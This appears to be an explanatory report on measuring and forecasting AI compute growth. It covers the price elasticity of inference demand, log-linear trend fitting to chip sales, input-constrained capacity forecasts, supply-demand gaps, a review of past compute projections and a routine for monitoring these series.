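A few agent tasks can also greatly change the average number of tokens per task. According to Epoch AI, the typical request on OpenRouter has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, and the typical coding request has about 25,000 input tokens. If each turn of a coding task is a typical coding request with 1,000 output tokens, a 20-turn task uses 520,000 tokens, 76 times as many as an ordinary question. If 1% of tasks changed from ordinary questions to such coding tasks, average tokens per task would be 1.75 times as high.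 With 100 turns per coding task, the average would be 4.8 times as high.

Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents doubled every month. Because this is a fixed group of people, almost all of the growth must have come from more use per person. The data don't show whether the researchers gave the agents more tasks or longer ones.

### Cheaper inference raises use

A split describes what happened, but it can't show what would have happened if one factor had stayed the same, because the factors affect each other. When inference gets cheaper, for example, people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect, and its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. For small changes, an elasticity of 2 means that a price cut of 1% raises use by 2%. If D is the quantity people buy at price p, then

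$$\varepsilon = -\frac{p}{D}\,\frac{dD}{dp}$$

If the price elasticity of demand, ε, is constant and the price falls by a factor of f, use grows by a factor of f^ε and total spending is multiplied by f^(ε−1). Spending therefore rises when ε is above 1, as *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) shows for inference.

Suppose better software cuts the compute needed per token to a tenth, and the price falls tenfold as a result:

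| Elasticity | Tokens used | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 0.1x |
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 0.32x |
| 1.0 | 10x | 1x |
| 1.3 | 20x | 2x |

With an elasticity of 1.3, the more efficient software doubles the demand for compute. That growth splits into 20x more tokens and 10x less compute per token. Without the better software, compute would have stayed flat rather than grown 20x, because people wanted the extra tokens only at the lower price.

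The true elasticity is hard to pin down. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes a demand curve instead of estimating one from data:

$$p = \omega f(q) - \delta t$$

Here t is the number of tokens sold, q is the model's quality, and ω and δ are constants. The elasticity is p / (ωf(q) − p), which is above 1 only while the price p is more than half of ωf(q), the highest price anyone would pay. Price cuts would therefore raise spending at first and lower it later, until a better model raised that maximum.

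Simple calculations from published trends give contradictory estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI. Google's tokens grew 6.7x in a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 13x a year, which would imply an elasticity of ln 6.7 / ln 13, or 0.74. Total AI revenue grew 4.2x. At the same rate of price decline, this means people bought 55 times as much AI of fixed quality, for an elasticity of 1.56. Spending would fall as AI gets cheaper under the first estimate and rise under the second.

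Neither number is a true elasticity, because both calculations attribute all growth to price. Much of the growth came from better models, new products and search summaries that users didn't request. Many users also pay a flat subscription, so a lower price per token gives them no direct reason to use more. The 13x figure is also narrow. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, it tracks the cost of answering one GPQA Diamond question with a model that scores at least 81.25%.

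Demand also affects price. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in 2026 and thinks the most likely cause was Anthropic and OpenAI buying more compute. If so, price and use would have risen together. A better estimate would need a price change that demand didn't cause, such as a developer cutting the price of an unchanged model while its competitors kept theirs. That estimate would still apply to only one part of the market, since Du finds that token prices span two orders of magnitude, with large differences in quality.

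### Compute, algorithms and number formats

Algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, because developers need experiments to find better methods. If training compute grows 5x in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. But if half of the efficiency gain on the same scale (an invented share) came from experiments that only the additional chips made possible, growth in compute was responsible for 80%. Both percentages are correct, but only the second is an estimate of how much growth would be lost if developers could get no more chips.

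Some hardware and software improvements help only when combined. Suppose a new chip does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit, while its predecessor has the same 8-bit speed and no faster mode. Installing the new chip but keeping the model at 8 bits doesn't speed up the arithmetic, and neither does converting the model to 4 bits on the old chip, but doing both doubles the arithmetic speed.

Even with logarithms, the order matters here, because whichever change comes last gets all the credit. A Shapley average would give each change a factor of 1.41, which is fair but doesn't describe the effect of either change by itself. The same problem affects real chips, because designers add low-precision modes expecting developers to adapt their models to use them.

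### Hardware, software or demand

An analyst's choice of unit can determine whether a gain appears as hardware or software. Epoch AI estimates that the world's agentic inference capacity grew 4.6x between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. GB300 and B300 chips alone provided about 47% of the agentic capacity by mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

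Suppose the world's agents processed six times as many tokens over that year (an invented figure):

| What the analyst divides by | Growth in that quantity | What remains | How it might be labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit computing power | 2.6x | 2.3x | Better software |
| Agentic inference capacity | 4.6x | 1.3x | Better software |
| Number of users (invented) | 2.0x | 3.0x | Higher demand per user |

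An analyst who uses H100e would attribute 47% of the growth to software, while one who uses agentic capacity would attribute 15%. The third analyst would see no hardware or software gain.

Analysts can count the same software gain as growth in hardware, software efficiency or demand, depending on what they measure. Suppose better software doubles the output of a GB300 running Kimi K3, raising it to the level Epoch AI's index implies. The index wouldn't change, because it already counted the chip at that output when Nvidia sold it. Tokens per H100e would double, which looks like a software gain. If a shortage had been limiting customers, their token use would also rise, and an analyst looking only at use would see growing demand.

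Comparing different tests can help separate the causes. SemiAnalysis points out that tests with single, fixed-length requests mostly reflect the speed of the chip and its low-level software. Agent tests also depend on how well the system stores and reuses long histories. If performance on the same chips improves much more in agent tests than in fixed-length tests, better handling of those histories is a likely reason.

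Combining factors measured in different units can count the same gain twice. For example, multiplying the 4.6x growth in agentic capacity by the 2.3x software gain per H100e would give 10.6x growth in tokens instead of the actual 6x, because both factors include the 1.8x gain from better memory, links and low-precision support.

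## Fitting trends and making forecasts

Splitting growth into its parts explains past growth, but projecting an indicator forward requires a growth rate. Most published rates come from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past values. The analyst's choices in fitting that line can change the forecast as much as the data do.

### Fitting the line

If y is the computing power sold in quarter t, the log-linear model is

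$$\ln y_t = a + bt + e_t$$

Here a sets the level, b is the slope, and e is the distance of each quarter from the line. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared distances as small as possible, which gives

$$b = \frac{\sum (t - \bar t)(\ln y_t - \overline{\ln y})}{\sum (t - \bar t)^2}$$

If t is in years, the annual growth factor is e^b. The formula for b multiplies each value by its distance from the middle of the period, so the first and last quarters have the most influence.

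In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted such a line to the H100e sold each quarter since 2022 and got growth of 3.3x a year, a doubling every 7 months. In October, Epoch AI reported 2.5x a year since 2024, a doubling every 9 months. The quarterly table published with the January figure is detailed enough to repeat the fit with different choices:

| Quarters in the fit | Growth per year | Doubling time, months |
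|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 to Q4 2025, everything in the table | 3.4x | 6.8 |
| Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.9x | 6.1 |
| Q2 2022 to Q3 2025, Nvidia and Google only | 3.6x | 6.6 |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.7x | 8.3 |
| Q4 2022 and Q4 2023 only | 5.9x | 4.7 |

Most of the revision came from changing the period used for the fit. The January data already gave 2.7x when fitted from 2024. Sales grew almost sixfold during 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the H100, so a trend line that starts in 2022 combines that surge with the slower growth since.

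The last quarter in the table is also incomplete. It includes Nvidia sales only up to 26 October 2025 and no AMD sales, so its total is 1.5 million H100e, compared with 3.9 million in the quarter before. Epoch AI doesn't state which quarters it used, but its 3.3x is much closer to the fit that includes this partial quarter than to the fit without it. If Epoch AI did include the partial quarter, this lowered its estimate and partly offset the effect of the old window, which made the rate too high for current purposes.

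Gaps in coverage have a smaller effect on the fitted rate. The data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, which creates an artificial jump. Epoch AI says these companies made less than 10% of all chips at that point and that the effect on the growth rate is probably minimal. In its table, however, they account for 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024, and leaving them out lowers the fitted rate from 3.9x to 3.6x.

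Epoch AI gave its January estimate a 90% range of 2.7x to 4.1x, and the October figure lies outside it. This isn't surprising, because the range covers only the scatter of the quarterly figures around one trend line. It depends on the doubtful assumption that a single growth rate applied throughout.

Sales were 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025. Two years later, they would reach 42 million a quarter at the old growth rate of 3.3 times a year, or 24 million at the new rate of 2.5 times a year. The two forecasts differ by a factor of (3.3 / 2.5)², or about 1.7.

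Analysts can fit a trend to the stock instead of the flow, but the stock's much smoother curve is misleading. Each total includes all earlier sales, so one error carries through to every later point, and the usual formula gives an uncertainty range that is far too narrow. A total that starts from zero in 2022 also grows very fast at first, regardless of the trend in sales. Fitting the flow and then adding up the projected sales is safer.

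An analyst fitting a trend to models or data centres has to choose between using only the record-setters and using a wider group. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites growth of 4 to 5x a year in training compute for notable models since 2010, while Epoch AI gets 5x a year since 2020 from the top five language models. The choice makes little difference here, but a series of records has few data points and can't show a decline.

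Plans for new sites can show a slowdown before the records do. Epoch AI found that the largest data centre's computing power doubled every seven months. At that rate, the record of 760,000 H100e in May 2026 would grow to about 1.4 million by November. According to Epoch AI, the record that November was 1.5 million, at Colossus 2. If the trend continued, the record would reach 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then. Unless someone builds a larger site, the doubling time will lengthen to about 11 months.

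### Allowing for breaks

A trend can jump to a new level, change its slope, or do both. To allow for this at a date τ, the analyst adds two terms:

$$\ln y_t = a + bt + c\,\mathbf{1}[t \ge \tau] + d\,\max(0,\ t - \tau)$$

The indicator term equals one from date τ onward and zero before, so c measures the jump at τ and d measures the change in slope. For example, Google's monthly tokens doubled between two announcements in mid-2025. If this was a one-time effect of a new product, it belongs in c, and fitting a line without c would count it as continuing growth.

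The date of a break in a trend is often uncertain. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's dashboard dates the faster trend from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. It shows a rise of 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A date taken from a known event is better evidence of a break than one chosen to make the line fit well, because even random scatter will seem to contain a break if enough dates are tried.

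Epoch AI sees some signs in the latest chip data that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but these signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

### How software gains upset a trend

Fast software gains raise what a unit of compute or a token can do, so a series may look steady while what it measures changes. Measuring a fixed reference workload at regular intervals, as the industry benchmark MLPerf does, addresses this. The Decoder reports Nvidia's claim that software alone made its GB300 racks 2.7 times as fast on DeepSeek-R1 in six months. In the same round of tests, the cloud company Lambda gained only 9% from software with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Both figures come from vendors, but they show why one workload isn't enough. Converting the 2.7x to 7.3x a year would also be a mistake, because the easiest improvements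 tend to come soon after a new chip's release.

According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, Artificial Analysis repeats its agent test when the software or the model changes, so only results with the same model show a trend in software.

Every reference workload eventually becomes obsolete. An analyst can continue the index by running the old and new workloads in the same quarter and linking their results. Suppose throughput on the old workload has reached 2.0 times its base level, and the new workload runs at 300 tokens per second in that quarter and 360 in the next. The index rises from 2.0 to 2.0 × 360 / 300 = 2.4, even though the new workload is much harder.

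Efficiency estimates also go out of date quickly. If efficiency grows 3x a year, the true figure will be 20% higher than the estimate after two months and double the estimate in less than eight. Analysts should therefore record when each estimate was measured, not when the article quoting it was published, and set a date after which they will stop using it.

Applying a growth rate from the wrong date causes similar errors. Satariano and colleagues projected about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, apparently by starting the nine-month doubling from August 2026. But their starting figure of 20 million H100e had already been sold by the end of 2025. From that date, the same growth rate, about 2.5x a year, gives over 300 million H100e by the end of 2028.

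Late disclosures change estimates for past quarters as well as the current one. When Amazon announced how many Trainium2 chips it had, Epoch AI cut its estimate by 44%. An analyst who joined the old figures for one quarter to corrected figures for the next would have seen a false collapse in Amazon's sales. The remedy is to save every release of the data as a dated vintage, calculate growth only within one vintage, and score each forecast against both the first release and the latest. Epoch AI's estimate of the world total also changed. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, and by May Epoch AI's figure was around 20 million. Both figures describe chips sold by late 2025, so the difference isn't four months of growth.

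Better training methods can make growth in compute appear to slow. GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2025. Anyone monitoring compute needs separate series for the compute used to train each leading model, the largest known training run, and each developer's total computing power. A fall in the first series alone could just mean that developers found a way to train with less compute.

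Forecasts that combine compute with efficiency should also carry the uncertainty of both. If one factor is uncertain by a factor f₁ either way and the other by f₂, and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by

$$F = \exp\sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2 + (\ln f_2)^2}$$

Suppose compute grows 5x a year, give or take a factor of 1.2, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, give or take a factor of 2. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, give or take a factor of 2.05, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from efficiency. If the same error repeats every year, the uncertainty after three years is a factor of 2.05³, or 8.6, and the forecast for total growth ranges from 390x to 29,000x.

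### Building a forecast from inputs

Extending a fitted line assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue. Forecasting from inputs makes those drivers explicit, so others can check them. The simplest version multiplies growth in spending by growth in chip performance per dollar. In May 2026, Epoch AI put spending growth at about 70% a year and growth in performance per dollar at about 30%, and expected computing capacity to grow by "something like 2-3×". If performance per dollar instead grows at 49% a year, as it has since 2023, the calculation gives 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5×, the same as the current trend in sales.

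Money can't buy chips that nobody can make or power. A fuller forecast therefore calculates how many chips each input allows and takes the lowest. In this example, the available amounts are invented, but the price, power and memory for each B200 come from Epoch AI's data:

| Input | Available in a year | Needed per B200 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for chips | $300 billion | $37,000 | 8.1 million | 20.5 million |
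| Power for computing equipment | 15 GW | 2.09 kW | 7.2 million | 18.2 million |
| Advanced packaging | 6.5 million packages | 1 | 6.5 million | 16.4 million |
| High-bandwidth memory | 1.1 billion GB | 186 GB | 5.9 million | 15.0 million |

Memory limits chip production here, so a larger budget would mostly raise prices. Making 20% more memory would allow only 10% more chips, because packaging would then become the limit. Real limits are a little less strict, since manufacturers can draw on their stocks or design chips that use less of whatever is scarce.

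The limit changes over time. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the chips' logic, held back production in 2025. In the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expects a severe memory shortage. By 2030, he expects the main limit to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print advanced chips. He doesn't think power in the United States will be a problem. Judging by Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI considers financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. However, it projected in June 2026 that the five largest cloud companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would require them to borrow or draw on savings.

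Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so most of the large sites that will open in the next two years are already under construction. Forecasts further ahead have to rely more on trends.

Capital spending buys data centres, so converting it to capacity requires the purchase price of a gigawatt rather than the yearly rent. In the same podcast, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, divided $600 billion of capital spending by the yearly rent, $10 to $13 billion per gigawatt, and got close to 50 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's figures for the New Carlisle site, $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, $600 billion buys about 19 gigawatts. As Patel suspected, some of that money pays for sites that will open in later years, but much less of it than the 50-gigawatt estimate implied.

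The slowest-growing input may not be the one that limits capacity yet. Suppose memory bandwidth currently allows only half as many tokens as computing power does. At the growth rates that Epoch AI estimates, 4.1x a year for bandwidth and 3.4x for computing power, bandwidth would take ln 2 / ln(4.1 / 3.4), or 3.7 years, to catch up. Until then, capacity would grow at bandwidth's faster rate.

### When demand outgrows supply

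In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10x a year and the chips' capacity 3.4x, and concluded that a shortage was likely near. If capacity is R times demand today, demand catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln(g_{\text{demand}} / g_{\text{capacity}})}$$

Epoch AI estimated capacity at 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, and demand at 200 million to 4 billion. Under the highest demand estimate and the lowest capacity estimate, demand is already 8 times capacity and overtook it almost two years ago. Under the opposite combination, capacity is 100 times demand and will be enough to meet it for more than four years.

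The growth rate of demand matters just as much. For requests of medium length, Epoch AI's capacity estimate is about 30 times the world's token use, if Exponential View's total includes input tokens. The time until demand catches up is then:

| Growth in demand per year | Evidence | Years until capacity runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | Epoch AI's estimate | 3.2 |
| 6.7x | Google's tokens, May 2025 to May 2026 | 5.0 |
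| 3.6x | Google's tokens, June 2025 to May 2026 | About 60 |

None of these fits the shortage that cloud companies were already reporting. The capacity estimate assumes that every chip serves customers and runs a fairly small model, so the real margin must be much lower than 30. The token figures can't show that demand had caught up with supply, but the roughly 30% rise in GPU rental prices in 2026 suggests that it had.

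Efficiency gains could also close the gap. If better models and software reduce the compute needed for a given quality of answer by 3x a year, capacity for that quality grows about 10x a year (3.4 × 3), as fast as Epoch AI's estimate of demand. Epoch AI says it left these gains out. It expects everyday users to move to smaller models while the largest ones serve work that justifies a high price. A forecast that demand will grow 10x a year therefore doesn't imply that the number of tokens from the largest models will grow as fast, because customers can't use more tokens than the chips produce.

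The same arithmetic applies to a company that grows faster than its industry. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and exceeds 80% within five. Slightly different rates change the result a lot:

| Two companies, per year | World, per year | Years until their share doubles | Years until they would need everything |
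|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 4x | 2.6x | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 3.3x | 2.6x | 2.9 | 6.7 |

The second row uses the latest growth in the world's stock. The third assumes that both companies grow as OpenAI would if it had 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and compute per watt kept improving by a third each year. The 12 gigawatts is one reading of OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts. The companies would slow down before the last column, since other buyers also want chips.

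After that, they could keep growing 4x a year only if the whole industry did. With chip performance per dollar improving by 30 to 49% a year, spending would have to rise 2.7 to 3.1x a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates spending of $1 trillion in 2027, which at that rate would reach $20 to $30 trillion three years later, or about a fifth to a quarter of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

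### How earlier forecasts did

Four earlier projections show how these methods perform:

| Projection | What it implied | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Training compute of the largest runs doubles every 3.4 months | Far too high |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is feasible by 2030 | Too early to score |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | 100 million H100e worldwide by December 2027 | Close, slightly low |
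| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Hyperscalers' capital spending continues to grow about 70% a year | Too low |

OpenAI's post *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5x a year. It warned against being confident that the trend would soon end, but didn't claim that it would last. Seven years of growth at 11.5x a year would multiply compute by about 340 times as much as seven years at 5x a year, the rate for frontier language models since 2020.

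The trend started in 2012 with AlexNet, which was trained on only two graphics cards, so later runs had a lot of room to use more chips. A forecast based on spending and hardware improvement would have shown the problem with extrapolating this trend. With hardware performance per dollar improving 1.3x a year, spending on the largest run would have had to rise almost ninefold each year to keep up. If the largest run cost $1 million in 2018, its equivalent in 2025 would have cost about $4 trillion.

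In 2024, Epoch AI extrapolated growth in training compute of about 4x a year and checked it against limits on power, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips. It assessed whether a training run of the projected size would be possible, not whether anyone would pay for it. Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, was close to the trend. Reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 requires another 400-fold increase, or 3x a year. But at 4x a year, someone should have completed a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, and no run that large is publicly known. Developers disclose so little that this doesn't yet show the projection was wrong. Epoch AI later repeated the analysis for Google DeepMind and still found that the bottlenecks could probably be overcome.

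The compute forecast published with the AI 2027 scenario started from 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projected growth of 2.25x a year, based on expected chip production and performance. At that rate, the total would be 18 million at the end of 2025, between Epoch AI's estimates of 16 million running and 20 million sold. It would reach 41 million at the end of 2026, while the latest growth rate would give about 50 million sold. The forecast has been good so far, though its growth rate looks a little too low.

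Epoch AI based its forecast of 70% growth in capital spending on the recent trend and the companies' own plans for 2026. By the third quarter, the five companies were spending $230 billion, 2.2 times as much as a year earlier. At 70% growth, they would have been spending about $178 billion. The companies may have raised their plans, but higher prices probably contributed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory has grown to nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, so rising memory prices quickly make chips more expensive. Epoch AI's forecast for compute was more accurate. The stock of compute grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, within the expected range of 2 to 3x.

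Four cases are too few to show which method is best, and two of them are less than two years old. But the least accurate forecast extended a trend line through record values without checking the implied cost. The most accurate one so far started from how much the industry could produce.

### A routine for a standing monitor

Anyone monitoring these trends should follow a few series from different sources and update them after chip designers report quarterly results. Nvidia's and Broadcom's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so data for the latest calendar quarter is usually incomplete at first and should be left out of fits until it is complete.

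| Series to update each quarter | Cross-check | What could be mistaken for a break |
|---|---|---|
| H100e sold, by chip model | Component supply and customs records | A partial quarter or a change of chip generation |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending and operating cash flow | Chip designers' revenue | Higher prices or payments for later years |
| Power and H100e at the largest sites, built and planned | Permits and company statements | One delayed or undiscovered site |
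| Leading developers' total compute | Cloud bills | A new contract that changes which compute counts |
| Google's API tokens | Requests and revenue | Longer reasoning or cached input |
| Throughput on fixed workloads | Results from more than one benchmark | A new model or number format |
| Price of a fixed level of performance | GPU rental prices | Discounts or a subsidised launch |
| Largest known training run | Developers' total compute | Non-disclosure |

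At each update, the analyst should save the new version of the data, refit the line with at least two starting dates, and record how much of any change in the growth rate came from new quarters and how much from revisions to old ones. It also helps to compare the fitted line with the input forecast. If spending and performance per dollar imply 3x growth while sales grow 2x, one of the inputs is wrong or something else is now limiting growth. Every forecast should state its unit, starting date and range so that others can score it later.

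One quarter of low sales is weak evidence that the trend has changed. In the January table, sales in complete quarters since the start of 2024 typically differ from the fitted line by about 7%. The 90% range for the next quarter runs from 16% below the line to 19% above it. If growth suddenly fell from 2.7x to 2.2x a year, sales would take five quarters to drop below the 90% range for that date, so anyone monitoring only sales would detect the slowdown more than a year late.

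An analyst can reasonably declare a break in a trend when two complete quarters in a row fall outside the range they published beforehand and a series from a different source moves in the same direction. The change should also persist through the next data revision and, if a new chip generation is arriving, through the first two quarters of its sales. A fall in chip sales would suggest weaker demand if GPU rental prices were also falling, or a shortage of parts or power if they were rising.
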